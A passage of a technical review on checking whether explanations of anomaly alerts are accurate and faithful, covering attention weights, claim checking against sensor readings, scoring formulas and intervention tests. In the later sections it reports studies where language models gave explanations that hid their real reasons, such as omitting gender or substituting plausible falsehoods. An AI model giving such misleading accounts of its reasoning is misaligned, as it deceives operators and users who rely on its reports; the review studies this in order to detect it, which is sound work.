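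In the simplest of their own tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word the same weight and retrained the model. On one news dataset, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that such datasets can't settle the question, because there is no reason to study the attention weights of a model that doesn't need attention. On the diabetes task the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped there. This check is also easy to run on a monitoring system. Sharma and Mehta's attention formula, as printed, always gives equal weights, so a detector that performed just as well with it as with learned weights would not need attention.

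They also trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which made the alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace had found look less remarkable.

Their strongest evidence came from passing the weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. If the learned weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped that network.

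| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

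The original model's weights beat both equal weights and the simple network's own weights on all four tasks. Weights from the deliberately different model were much worse on three of the four. Learned attention evidently carries information about which words matter for the task.

Attention weights can help another network by marking informative words, even if the original model reached its answer in a different way. Helping another network therefore doesn't quite show which words the original model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves describe this kind of importance as independent of the model. For an alert, it would be evidence that flow is a useful reading for spotting the fault, and weaker evidence that flow set off this detector.

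The last row of the table also supports both sides. It comes from complete, working models, and versions of them matched the originals' F1 scores while putting their attention weight on quite different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that this should make anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention weights cautious. The two sides ended up disagreeing less than their papers' titles suggest.

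### Measuring information and asking people

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) asked whether the vectors with the highest attention also contain the most information about the model's output. They grouped the vectors across a test set by attention rank, with all the top-ranked vectors in one group, all the second-ranked vectors in another, and so on. They then estimated the mutual information (also called information gain) between each group and the output.

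The agreement between attention rank and information depended on the formula for attention. Measured by a version of τ that gives more importance to the top ranks, it averaged 0.80 for additive attention, the type in Sharma and Mehta's paper, and 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, the type in today's language models. When Wen and colleagues trained models to attend differently, τ for additive attention fell by no more than 0.09.

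This is the most favorable result for attention among the experiments on text, but it doesn't justify treating the attention weights for a single alert as an explanation. The method describes ranks averaged over many texts. It worked poorly when the weights were close together, so a ranking of sensors with weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would mean little. It also covers only the vectors that enter the attention layer, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that linking those vectors to the original inputs would take further work.

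In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) recruited 180 volunteers without a background in the field and divided them into nine groups. Everyone saw a network's classifications of bird photographs. Five groups also saw heat maps of the important parts of each image, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation. The volunteers then predicted when the network would be right or wrong. Those with heat maps did not do significantly better than those with no explanation. Explanations based on recognisable concepts, or on what would have to change for a different answer, did help.

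Despite the title, none of the five heat-map methods uses attention weights. They calculate importance from gradients, altered images or other signals inside the network. With an average of only 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. The study is a useful warning that highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a model may not help people predict its mistakes, but it has little bearing on whether attention weights are faithful.

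### Moving the attention in language models

Most of the older experiments used recurrent classifiers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested autoregressive language models, which write text one token at a time. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3.2. They hypothesized that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry earlier context forward. If these tokens do so by attracting attention, increasing the attention they receive should help the model use that context.

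Dangal and Shakya added a fixed bonus to the score of every such token before the model converted scores to weights. At the largest bonus, the average weight on these tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA. The paper's summary reports these changes as increases of 16 and 24 percent, which are relative to the small starting averages and are not shares of total attention.

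Performance did not change as predicted. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points when the relevant context was 10 to 30 tokens back, but got 0.3 points worse at 40 to 90 tokens. The larger LLaMA got worse, by up to 5 points, though that result comes from only two runs.

In a related experiment, inserting commas between clauses damaged predictions much less than inserting random words did, and sometimes improved them. This may explain the earlier result, because a new comma gives the model another vector in which to gather information, whereas a bonus only redirects attention to existing vectors. However, the random words went into different positions from the commas, so position may explain part of the difference between them.

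The null results are weaker evidence than they seem. Dangal and Shakya confirmed that attention had moved only for tokens five places back, while many of the behavioural tests involved much longer distances. The models are also very small by current standards.

In a test of recalling names from a text, OPT succeeded in 84 percent of trials at 80 tokens and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5 percent. OPT's attention had also faded less at that distance, by 82 percent against LLaMA's 90, so the model that kept more attention remembered more. Dangal and Shakya present the recall result as the opposite of what fading attention would predict, but their own numbers fit that prediction. The comparison doesn't refute a link between attention and recall, though two models are too few to establish one.

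The evidence still supports a narrower finding, that moving some attention towards particular tokens did not reliably change the model's behaviour in the expected direction. Explanation methods that treat a token's weight as its effect rely on the assumption that it would.

### A log report written from attention

The log chatbot whose readability scores came up earlier relies on that assumption (*AnomalyExplainerBot*, Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues, 2025). A small language model, RoBERTa, labels each line of a system log as normal or anomalous. An algorithm turns the attention weights for flagged lines into a report, and users can discuss the result with a chatbot that runs on GPT-4o.

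The algorithm works in four steps:

1. It averages the attention each token receives over all positions, heads and layers, and lists the tokens with the highest averages.
2. It calculates the entropy of each head's weights and lists the heads with the lowest entropy as the most focused.
3. It ranks the layers by how focused their heads are.
4. It adds a warning if special tokens, such as the start marker, receive more than a set amount of attention.

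Averaging attention weights ignores the size and direction of the value vectors, so the top token may have contributed little. It also weights every position equally. In the last layer of the standard RoBERTa classifier, only attention from the start marker affects the label, because the classifier uses only that position's final vector.

Choosing heads by low entropy also favors heads that only feed a sink. A head that puts 97 percent of its weight on the start marker and 1 percent on each of three log words has an entropy of 0.24 bits, so it ranks above a head that divides its weight equally between two informative words, which has an entropy of 1 bit. A reader may notice this problem from the warning in step 4, but the printed algorithm leaves the special tokens in the scores. The system also uses Captum, a software library that calculates attributions from gradients or altered inputs,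 but the printed algorithm takes only tokens and attention weights.

RoBERTa's detection accuracy was 99.6 percent on 500 test lines. Falcon-7B, another model in the comparison, reached 95.4 percent without finding any anomalies, which implies that the test contained about 23. RoBERTa made two errors, both missed anomalies, so it found about 21 of the 23. With so few cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 72 and 99 percent. These numbers measure only whether RoBERTa labeled the lines correctly, so its accuracy would still be 99.6 percent if the report listed words at random.

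Thirteen people gave feedback, one of them a security analyst. Most rated the chatbot's explanations as helpful, and seven said they somewhat trusted its predictions. Participants found the suggested actions and the reasons for the anomaly most useful, but the algorithm outputs neither. Seven participants either didn't use the attention and attribution visualisations or didn't find them useful, partly because the pages timed out. Balasubramanian and colleagues had no comparison group and did not test whether the reasons were correct. The study therefore gives some evidence that people like having a chatbot explain a log, but almost none about whether attention improves the explanation.

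### Where attention weights are good evidence

Attention is more informative when each weight applies directly to a named reading and someone has tested how the weights affect predictions. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, built a model that predicts hospital patients' next measurements from the latest value and recent trend of each variable. When they set the three largest attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest, mean squared error rose by 0.0417. Doing the same to the three smallest weights changed it by about 0.00001. Part of this difference is expected, because removing a large weight changes a sum more than removing a small one, but the test does show that the most attended variables affected the model's predictions.

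Even here, the weights cover only part of the calculation. The model adds its attention results to the variable's last measured value, which doesn't pass through attention. In one example, a patient's creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was 8.89 mg/dL and the model predicted 9.34. Attention accounted for only the 0.45 increase, so a report based on the weights could show which variables the model used for that increase, but not that most of the 9.34 came from the last measurement.

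Attention weights can also be checked against known faults. In *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025), deliberate falsification had made one sensor's readings drift. The detector's attention across sensors gave that sensor a higher weight than usual, but its attention across time gave it a lower one, about 0.145 against 0.17 for the others. An engineer could use either weight to find the bad sensor, but only after learning from known cases whether that weight rises or falls for a faulty sensor.

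Attention weights can also help flag an unreliable explanation even if they don't show why the model produced it. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the attention that sinks receive to help detect hallucinations. A monitoring team could use such a signal to hold back a doubtful explanation, much as it might schedule pump maintenance based on a vibration reading before anyone knows the fault.

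*Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) uses attention weights in a limited way that suits explanations of sensor alerts. Its detector for water plants predicts each sensor's reading from related sensors. The prediction errors show which sensor is behaving strangely, the predicted values show what it should have read, and the attention weights suggest which other sensors are related to it. In the cooling loop, an explainer with the same information could use the errors to report that flow is too low and the attention weights to suggest checking the motor current next.

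## How can an explanation's statements be checked against the data?

Claim checking compares every statement in an explanation with the recorded data. For a message that coolant flow has fallen to 88 L/min, this means checking whether the flow sensor's log shows a fall to that value.

### From sentences to claims

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the text into claims, each of which makes one checkable statement.
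2. Put each claim into a fixed form, such as sensor, value, direction, time and cause.
3. Compute the true answer from the readings, or look it up in a record of known faults.
4. Compare the two and label the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify.
5. Combine the labels into a score.

The two messages about the cooling loop contain five claims.

| Claim | Fixed form | Source of the truth | Result |
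|---|---|---|---|
| A: flow has fallen to 88 L/min | flow, 88, down | Readings | Supported |
| A: motor current has fallen to 19 A | current, 19, down | Readings | Supported |
| A: there is a restriction on the suction side | cause: suction blockage | Inspection | Supported |
| B: outlet temperature has reached 48 °C | temperature, 48, up | Readings | Contradicted (41 °C) |
| B: a cooling fan is failing | cause: fan | Inspection | Contradicted |

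Checking even this small example requires some decisions. B's temperature claim has the wrong value but the right direction, since 41 °C is slightly above normal. Neither message gives a time, so the checker has to assume that both describe 14:05. "Fallen" also needs a reference point, because if flow had been 85 L/min a minute earlier, it would be below normal but rising.

A's last sentence, "Inspect the strainer", isn't in the table. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) told a language model to extract claims from explanations of numerical data but leave out recommended actions. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring accuracy, but the recommendation is the part an operator is most likely to act on. A checker for alerts could treat "Inspect the strainer" as a claim that the strainer is blocked.

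The program that extracts an explanation's claims should not have access to the right answers, because it might then interpret a vague phrase as a correct claim. *AnomalyJev*, which scores explanations of defects in photographs, follows this rule by giving a small language model only the explanation. The model answers 15 fixed questions, such as which type of defect the text names, by choosing from a list of options. Because an early version was trained only on detailed explanations, it assigned a defect type to every test sentence that said only that there was a defect. After training on examples without details, it handled 83 percent of these sentences correctly.

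A simpler method, like Klymenko's rule about numbers, skips the extraction and only looks for invented numbers. *HeriKGQA* (2026), a system that answers questions about sensors at heritage sites, has a similar rule, which doesn't check that a number belongs to the right sensor or time. It would accept "Flow has risen from 88 to 100 L/min", because both numbers are in the evidence. *CaTS-Bench* (2025) gives a real example of this problem, a caption that puts an index's peak of 102.48 in 2018 instead of 2017. For questions about anomalies, *HeriKGQA* reduces the risk by having a separate program decide whether a limit has been exceeded and requiring the answer to begin with that program's decision.

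### Which claims the readings can settle

A program that knows what is normal can check a claim about a sensor, value, direction or time using only the readings. Feng, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 169 functions for this purpose in *Decoupling Perception from Description*. Each computes one property of a set of readings, such as a single sensor's range or how closely several sensors move together. The program ignores any property that doesn't exist for the data, such as a correlation when there is only one sensor, so a description isn't penalized for leaving it out.

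The checker also has to choose which data to use, which is harder in a plant with thousands of sensors. *TSVer* (2025), a test of fact-checking against time series, treats this choice as a separate task. A model picks the relevant series, then the relevant time ranges, and then judges the claim.

Feng and colleagues left out causes because inferring them requires assumptions beyond the observed data. In the cooling loop, a partly closed valve on the suction side could produce the same readings as the blocked strainer. Checking the named cause therefore requires a planted fault, a reliable repair record or an inspection.

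Some explanations include claims about the explainer's own methods, which neither the readings nor a repair record can confirm. *Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection and Explanation* (Cherkaoui, 2025) quotes one that cites "z-score detection" as the way the model found a spike of more than three standard deviations. A program can measure the spike, but the readings can't confirm that the model calculated anything. Other explanations cited forecasting methods that nobody had given the model.

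Checking such claims requires a log of what the system did. *SMAD* (2026), a detection system made up of several AI agents, keeps such a log and audits its reports against it. In one report, the audit found 8 of 12 claims supported, 2 partly supported and 2 unsupported, and it kept only the 8 supported claims. The audit is deliberately cautious, so it also removes some correct claims. It doesn't test whether the flagged readings were abnormal, so a report on a false alarm could pass.

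### Faithfulness and completeness

*AnomalyJev* turns the checked claims into two scores. Faithfulness measures whether the stated details are right, and completeness measures how many of the true details the explanation gives. Let $v$ be 1 if the explanation is right about whether there is an anomaly, and 0 otherwise. For a real anomaly with $K$ attributes to check, let $n$ be the number that the explanation states, $w$ the number it gets wrong and $r$ the number it gets right. Then

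$$F=v\left[1-\beta\,\mathbf{1}[w\ge 1]-\gamma\,\frac{\max(w-1,0)}{\max(n-1,1)}\right],$$

$$C=v\left[(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\frac{r}{K}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[w\ge 1]$ is 1 if at least one attribute is wrong and 0 otherwise. The settings are $\alpha=\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.25$. The first error therefore costs half the faithfulness score, and further errors cost up to another quarter. If there is no anomaly, both scores equal $v$.

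In the cooling loop, suppose the two attributes are the main abnormal sensor (flow) and the cause (a blocked strainer).

| Explanation | Stated ($n$) | Wrong ($w$) | Right ($r$) | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "There is an anomaly" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

For B, faithfulness is $1-0.5-0.25\times\tfrac{1}{1}=0.25$. Both scores are needed to tell the three apart, because the bare statement ties with A on faithfulness, having no wrong details, and with B on completeness, having no right ones.

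B gets half marks for completeness just for reporting an anomaly. That is reasonable for photographs, where the model has to detect whether there is a defect. But an explainer that runs only after an alert gets these marks automatically whenever the alert is genuine. For a false alarm, it gets zero on both scores unless it identifies the alarm as false, so the results depend heavily on how many false alarms the test includes.

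The scores also don't measure anything outside the list of attributes. If A had contained the false claim that flow had risen, it would still score 1 for both faithfulness and completeness. With direction as a third attribute, it would score 0.5 for faithfulness and 0.83 for completeness. A single error halves the faithfulness score however many correct details surround it, which is a sensible choice if one wrong detail could send an operator to the wrong machine.

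### Agreement with experts

*AnomalyJev* tested the scores on 640 explanations of product photographs, using more than 1,600 ratings from two experts. Both experts rated the faithfulness of 440 explanations, written by 11 models about 40 images, and the completeness of 220 of them. Their ratings were identical about nine times out of ten. One expert also rated explanations from a second dataset.

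The table gives each method's Spearman correlation with the first expert on the main dataset. The correlation is 1 when two rankings match exactly and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Scoring method | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 (word overlap with a reference text) | 0.205 | 0.124 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap with a reference text) | 0.314 | 0.251 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.245 | 0.239 |
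| Gemini 3.5 Flash, short prompt, no true answer | 0.524 | 0.575 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating overall quality | 0.909 | 0.850 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, using the experts' criteria | 0.967 | 0.914 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the experts' criteria | 0.967 | 0.884 |
| Claims extracted by Gemini 3.5 Flash, then the formulas | 0.942 | 0.883 |
| *AnomalyJev* | 0.940 | 0.890 |

Word overlap did badly, probably because an explanation can name the wrong defect and still share most of its words with the reference. Giving a mid-sized judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, the true answer in words as well as a marked-up image raised its correlation on faithfulness from 0.864 to 0.946. With the words alone, it reached 0.941. The best judges matched the experts slightly better than the formulas did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $8.85 per thousand explanations, compared with $0.06 for *AnomalyJev*.

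These correlations probably overstate how well the formulas perform. The experts also wrote the study, and their rating instructions closely resembled the scoring rule. Half of the 440 explanations were about products with no defect, where the rating depended only on whether the model said there was no defect. A score based on that verdict alone reached a correlation of 0.871 for faithfulness. On physical defects such as scratches and cracks, the correlation for *AnomalyJev* fell to 0.715, while the two strongest judges stayed at about 0.84. The details mattered more for completeness, where the correlation with the experts' average was 0.608 for the verdict alone and 0.877 for the full set of claims.

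The study then scored 11,586 explanations to see whether models trained specifically for anomaly detection explain defects better. The five specialised models averaged 0.503 for faithfulness and 0.543 for completeness, compared with 0.439 and 0.514 for the six general-purpose models. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance, although with only 11 models the test could have missed a real but modest advantage.

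AnomalyGPT, a specialised model, ranked first for faithfulness largely because its stock sentences rarely included details that the formulas could mark wrong. It often stated the number of defects, but the formulas didn't check those claims because that number wasn't one of the attributes.

### From photographs to time series

A defect in a photograph has a type and a location, and the dataset's labels give both. An alert also involves times, sizes, directions and relations between sensors. This makes it harder to extract statements from an explanation, but the sensor readings provide much of the ground truth without manual labelling.

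Chen and colleagues checked explanations from two models trained to answer questions about time series. The readings supported 49.4 percent of one model's claims and 50.1 percent of the other's. In one explanation, one model put a peak of 3.2724 at position 72, but the reading there was 0.2344 and the peak was at position 100.

Only 2.1 and 11.2 percent of whole explanations passed a strict check of their facts. One wrong claim is enough to fail an explanation, so low pass rates are not surprising. If each of five claims had an independent 50 percent chance of being right, all five would be right about 3 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, checked the claims. A person who labelled 240 of them without seeing its answers agreed with it on 95.8 percent. The two models tested have only about 7 billion parameters each, so larger models may do better.

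Checks on explanations of time series should also measure how much an explanation leaves out. Feng and colleagues scored 2,000 descriptions on precision (how accurate the stated numbers are) and recall (how many of the requested properties the description gets right). One model had the second-highest precision of the 11 they compared, 0.348, but its recall was 0.024, and their program found checkable claims in only 525 of its descriptions. Their own model had a precision of 0.399 and a recall of 0.186, with checkable claims in all but one description, but it had the advantage of training on the same kinds of properties.

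### Raters who can see the true anomaly

People can also check explanations if they can see what really happened. Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny but Trusted*, trained a small model called VisAnomReasoner to find and explain anomalies in plots of sensor data and similar series. For 25 plots, six volunteers rated the explanations the model wrote before and after this training, without knowing which version had written each one. Each plot showed the true anomaly shaded in red and the model's predicted interval in blue.

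| Criterion (1–5 scale) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The plot supports the claims | 2.27 | 3.94 |
| The type of anomaly is right | 2.03 | 3.75 |
| Avoids unsupported claims | 1.91 | 3.84 |
| Gives enough detail to justify the decision | 1.75 | 3.85 |

In 112 cases, the same volunteer rated both explanations of a plot. The trained model's explanation got the higher average rating in 104 cases and the other explanation did in 4, with 4 ties. The mean difference was 1.85 points.

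Raters who see the true interval can catch an explanation that describes the wrong part of the plot. They can also judge descriptions that are hard to put into a formula, such as a change in the shape of a repeating pattern. But an average of 3.84 for avoiding unsupported claims doesn't show how many claims were false or which ones. The blue shading may also have influenced the ratings, because a volunteer who saw that the model had picked the wrong interval might have marked down everything else. The 112 comparisons cover only 25 plots, so they aren't fully independent.

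### Vague claims, tolerances and wrong labels

The caption with the misdated peak also described the index as having "increased steadily", although it dipped in 2014 and declined after 2017. A program can reject this description only if someone has decided how large a dip "steadily" allows. Other statements are too vague to be wrong. "The cooling system is behaving unusually" fits every alert in the plant, so it should get no credit for completeness. *AnomalyJev* similarly gives no credit for locating a defect in a photograph when the defect covers at least seven of the nine squares in a grid, because almost any answer would be correct.

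Checking a number in an explanation requires a tolerance, and the size of that tolerance can determine whether the number counts as correct. *TSQueryBench* (2026) includes a spike from 16.17 to 89.20, a rise of about 452 percent, and an explanation that gives the rise as 470.4 percent. The error is about 4 percent of the true figure, so the claim would pass with a tolerance of 5 percent but fail with one of 2 percent.

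Feng and colleagues avoid a sharp cut-off by giving a claim with error $e$ a score of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the tolerance for each property. With $\sigma$ at 2 L/min and a true flow of 88, a claim of 88 scores 1, a claim of 90 scores 0.61 and a claim of 94 scores 0.01. A small error can still matter if it crosses an alarm limit. With a limit of 94 L/min, reporting 95 when the flow is 93 would turn an abnormal reading into a normal one.

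Allowing for small timing errors can hide larger ones. Zhou and colleagues widened each interval that their model predicted by 100 time steps on both sides before checking whether it overlapped a true anomaly. About 28 percent of the widened intervals missed every true anomaly, compared with 43.8 percent of the original intervals. They widened the intervals because the model had to read positions off a plot with few axis labels. But the shortest test series had only 200 steps, so a widened interval could cover all of it. For an alert, a reasonable tolerance depends on the process. A one-minute error may not matter for a slow temperature drift, but if a valve closed 20 seconds before the flow fell, it could make the effect appear to come before the cause.

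The labels can also be wrong, and public collections of anomalies contain known labelling errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore showed each plot and its label to four models and removed the example if most of them disagreed with the label. This removed 5 of 3,321 examples, whose labels were ambiguous or inconsistent with the plots when checked manually. The method can't catch a wrong label that the models also accept.

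Overlapping categories cause a related problem. Cherkaoui inserted anomalies of known types into signals, told an older language model which values were abnormal and asked it to explain them. A second language model judged whether each explanation matched the inserted type. Only 30 percent matched overall, with rates ranging from zero for gradual drifts to 84 percent for outliers. The model seems to have truly failed on drifts. The 48 percent rate for sudden spikes is harder to interpret because the definitions of "outlier" and "sudden spike" both describe a brief deviation, so an explanation could use the wrong label and still describe the data correctly.

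In a plant, the record is often a repair log, which may list what the technician replaced rather than what caused the fault. If the log for 14:05 said "worn pump" because someone fitted a new pump and also cleared the strainer, explanation A's scores would drop to 0.5 for faithfulness and 0.75 for completeness. A developer who finds such a disagreement should check the log before concluding that the explainer is wrong.

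## Does the explanation give the detector's real reasons?

In the cooling loop at 14:05, an explainer could truthfully report that outlet temperature was 1 °C above normal, even though the detector would have raised the alert at a normal temperature too. Finding out which readings affected the alert requires changing them and running the detector again.

### Restoring a reading to normal

The intervention test sets an input that the explanation cites to its normal value, keeps the other inputs unchanged and recomputes the detector's score. The cooling-loop detector raises an alert when its score exceeds 16.

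| Reading restored | New score | Alert? | Share of score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | Yes | – |
| Flow | 5 | No | 0.88 |
| Motor current | 37 | Yes | 0.10 |
| Outlet temperature | 40 | Yes | 0.02 |

Explanation B fails because it attributes the alert to a high temperature. Explanation A passes because it cites flow, although its remark about motor current has only weak support. The reverse test gives the same result. When flow is the only abnormal reading, the score is 36 and the alert goes off, but the score is 1 when only temperature is abnormal.

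*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on sound recordings from an industrial wood planer. The detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal recordings, and its anomaly score is the error in the reproduction. The training set had 4,327 ten-second recordings of normal operation. The test set had 3,235, of which 105 contained a broken, stuck or unevenly thick board.

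Six attribution methods highlighted the parts of a recording that supposedly raised the score. Elrashid and colleagues replaced those parts with the network's own reproduction of them, as an estimate of how a normal machine would have sounded, and ran the detector again. With $E_1$ and $E_2$ for the error before and after, the faithfulness score is

$$FF=\max\left(1-\frac{E_2}{E_1},\,0\right).$$

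The last column of the cooling-loop table uses the same formula.

One study compared a standard autoencoder with one trained to fill in hidden parts of recordings. The second model was slightly worse at detection. Its average AUC, the probability that an anomalous recording scores higher than a normal one, was 0.864, against 0.885 for the standard model, a small difference given how much both varied between training runs. But its highlights had higher faithfulness scores with all six methods. They also agreed better with the intervals that experts had marked in 46 recordings, with a best F-score of 0.63 against 0.55.

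The most faithful method was the error map, which shows where the detector reproduced its input worst. This is expected, because the detector's score is the average of that map. One version of the test replaced only segments that overlapped with the experts' marks, so it partly measures agreement with experts. If the detector had reacted to a hum that no expert marked, this version would not have tested the hum. To test a written explanation this way, a developer would first have to extract the sensor and time from the text.

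### Comparing a narrator's text with attributions

When the explainer is separate from the detector, developers can compute attributions from the detector and compare them with the text. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) proposed checking whether the text puts the inputs in the right order of importance (rank), says correctly which way each one pushed the result (sign), and states their values correctly.

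They used SHAP, which averages an input's effect over all combinations with the other inputs. In the cooling loop, the squared deviation of a normal reading averages 1, so SHAP gives each sensor its squared deviation minus 1, which is 35 for flow, 3 for current and 0 for temperature. A gets the order and values right, while B cites a sensor that contributed nothing and gets its value wrong.

A second language model extracts the ranks, signs and values from the text without seeing the attributions, and a program compares them with the attributions. In a trial, this procedure flagged all 60 texts written from scrambled attributions and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct texts written by people.

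In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) applied the three checks to explanations of unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. Each model explained 400 decisions.

| Explainer | Value correct (%) | Sign correct (%) | Rank correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
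| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

The smaller models copied the numbers well but often made sign errors, misstating whether a factor counted for or against the person, so a check for invented numbers would have missed most of their errors. In 86 percent of the sign errors, the text presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. GPT-4o mini did this in 37 of 39 cases where an employee's one to five years of experience had counted in their favour. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods.

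Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had provoked the same behaviour by reversing the signs of the attributions before giving them to the explainers. Depending on the explainer, 15 to 31 percent of the signs in the texts matched the original attributions rather than the reversed ones, while ordinary errors would have produced about 4 percent. The explainers had apparently replaced odd reasons with sensible ones. In a plant, this could hide a serious defect in the detector. If a detector has learned to treat steady pressure as a warning sign, an engineer needs to know that, but the explainer may write that the pressure was unstable.

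### An audit in four layers

A study from education offers a fuller model for checking a narrator. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, estimated how much advanced mathematics courses raise a student's chance of enrolling in a four-year college. A statistical model made each estimate, and a separate procedure broke it down into a ledger of contributions. For one student, the ledger read, in rounded percentage points,

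$$22.9-4.6-4.1+3.8+3.1-1.6+2.0=21.5.$$

The first number is the average effect. The next five are contributions from factors such as the type of school and earlier mathematics results, and the last is a remainder that the procedure couldn't attribute to any factor. SHAP leaves no such remainder, so a text based on it can make an explanation look more complete than it is.

A language model turned the ledgers into prose, and a smaller one learned from these examples to produce the estimate, ledger and prose by itself. The audit has four layers:

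1. The ledger must add up, every factor it cites must appear in the prose with its value and contribution, and every number in the prose must come from the ledger.
2. The cited factors must be the ones that influenced the original estimate.
3. The recommended action must match the one that the original estimate implies.
4. A separate count records how often the text recommends the courses to students they would harm.

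For the cooling loop, the first layer would check that 36, 4 and 1 add up to 41. The second would check that the message cites flow, and the third that it treats the event as an alert. The fourth might count how often messages tell operators to ignore a real fault.

In a test on 1,834 students, 98.8 percent of the small model's texts passed the first layer. The most important factor matched the original model's for 80.6 percent of students. The two models' decisions agreed 98.1 percent of the time, but only because the small model recommended the courses to everyone, including all 34 students for whom the original model had recommended against them.

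The contrast was sharper in simulations where the true effects were known. When the statistical model estimated the effects from data, 99.8 percent of the texts still passed the first layer, although about a quarter of the factors they cited had no real influence. When Pan and colleagues supplied the true effects instead, the texts cited no irrelevant factors. So almost all the false reasons came from the statistical model, and the language model restated them in confident prose.

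The first layer has another weakness here, because the small model wrote both the ledger and the prose. Their agreement shows that the text is consistent, but not that the model used the ledger to reach its estimate. For an alert, the ledger should come from the detector itself.

### When the language model is the detector

If a language model decides whether readings are abnormal, developers have to find its reasons by experiment. In *Walk the Talk?*, for example, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it picked the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it still picked the woman 70 percent of the time, but none of its explanations in either case mentioned gender.

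Their general method measures the effect of each concept, meaning a piece of information such as a candidate's age:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and suggests other values for them.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten version 50 times.
4. The concept's causal effect is the difference between the two sets of answers, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the answer probabilities are identical.
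5. The second model counts how often the explanations present the concept as a reason.
6. Faithfulness is the correlation, across concepts, between the causal effects and these citation rates.

With $P$ for the original answer probabilities and $P'$ for those after the change, the divergence is

$$D(P'\Vert P)=\sum_y P'(y)\ln\frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}.$$

In a made-up example, a language model calls the 14:05 readings abnormal in 90 percent of runs, and a developer restores each reading in turn.

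| Reading restored | Runs that still say "abnormal" | Causal effect | Explanations citing the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 20% | 1.36 | 30% |
| Motor current | 80% | 0.04 | 20% |
| Outlet temperature | 85% | 0.01 | 95% |

The correlation is −0.41. The model relies on flow, but its explanations mention temperature. A correlation based on three concepts is unstable, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model to pool information across questions. They used 30 questions per task and report 90 percent credible intervals.

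| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which are now old. The individual cases are more informative. In a question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude's explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answer, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, 0.32.

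The second model sometimes makes mistakes when rewriting, and changing one concept at a time can miss the influence of correlated concepts. The method also checks only whether an explanation cites a concept as a reason, so alert explanations would still need a check of their claims.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) computes SHAP values for the language model's own predictions and checks the model's explanations against them. Computing these values requires many runs of the model, so the study sampled 250 cases from each dataset.

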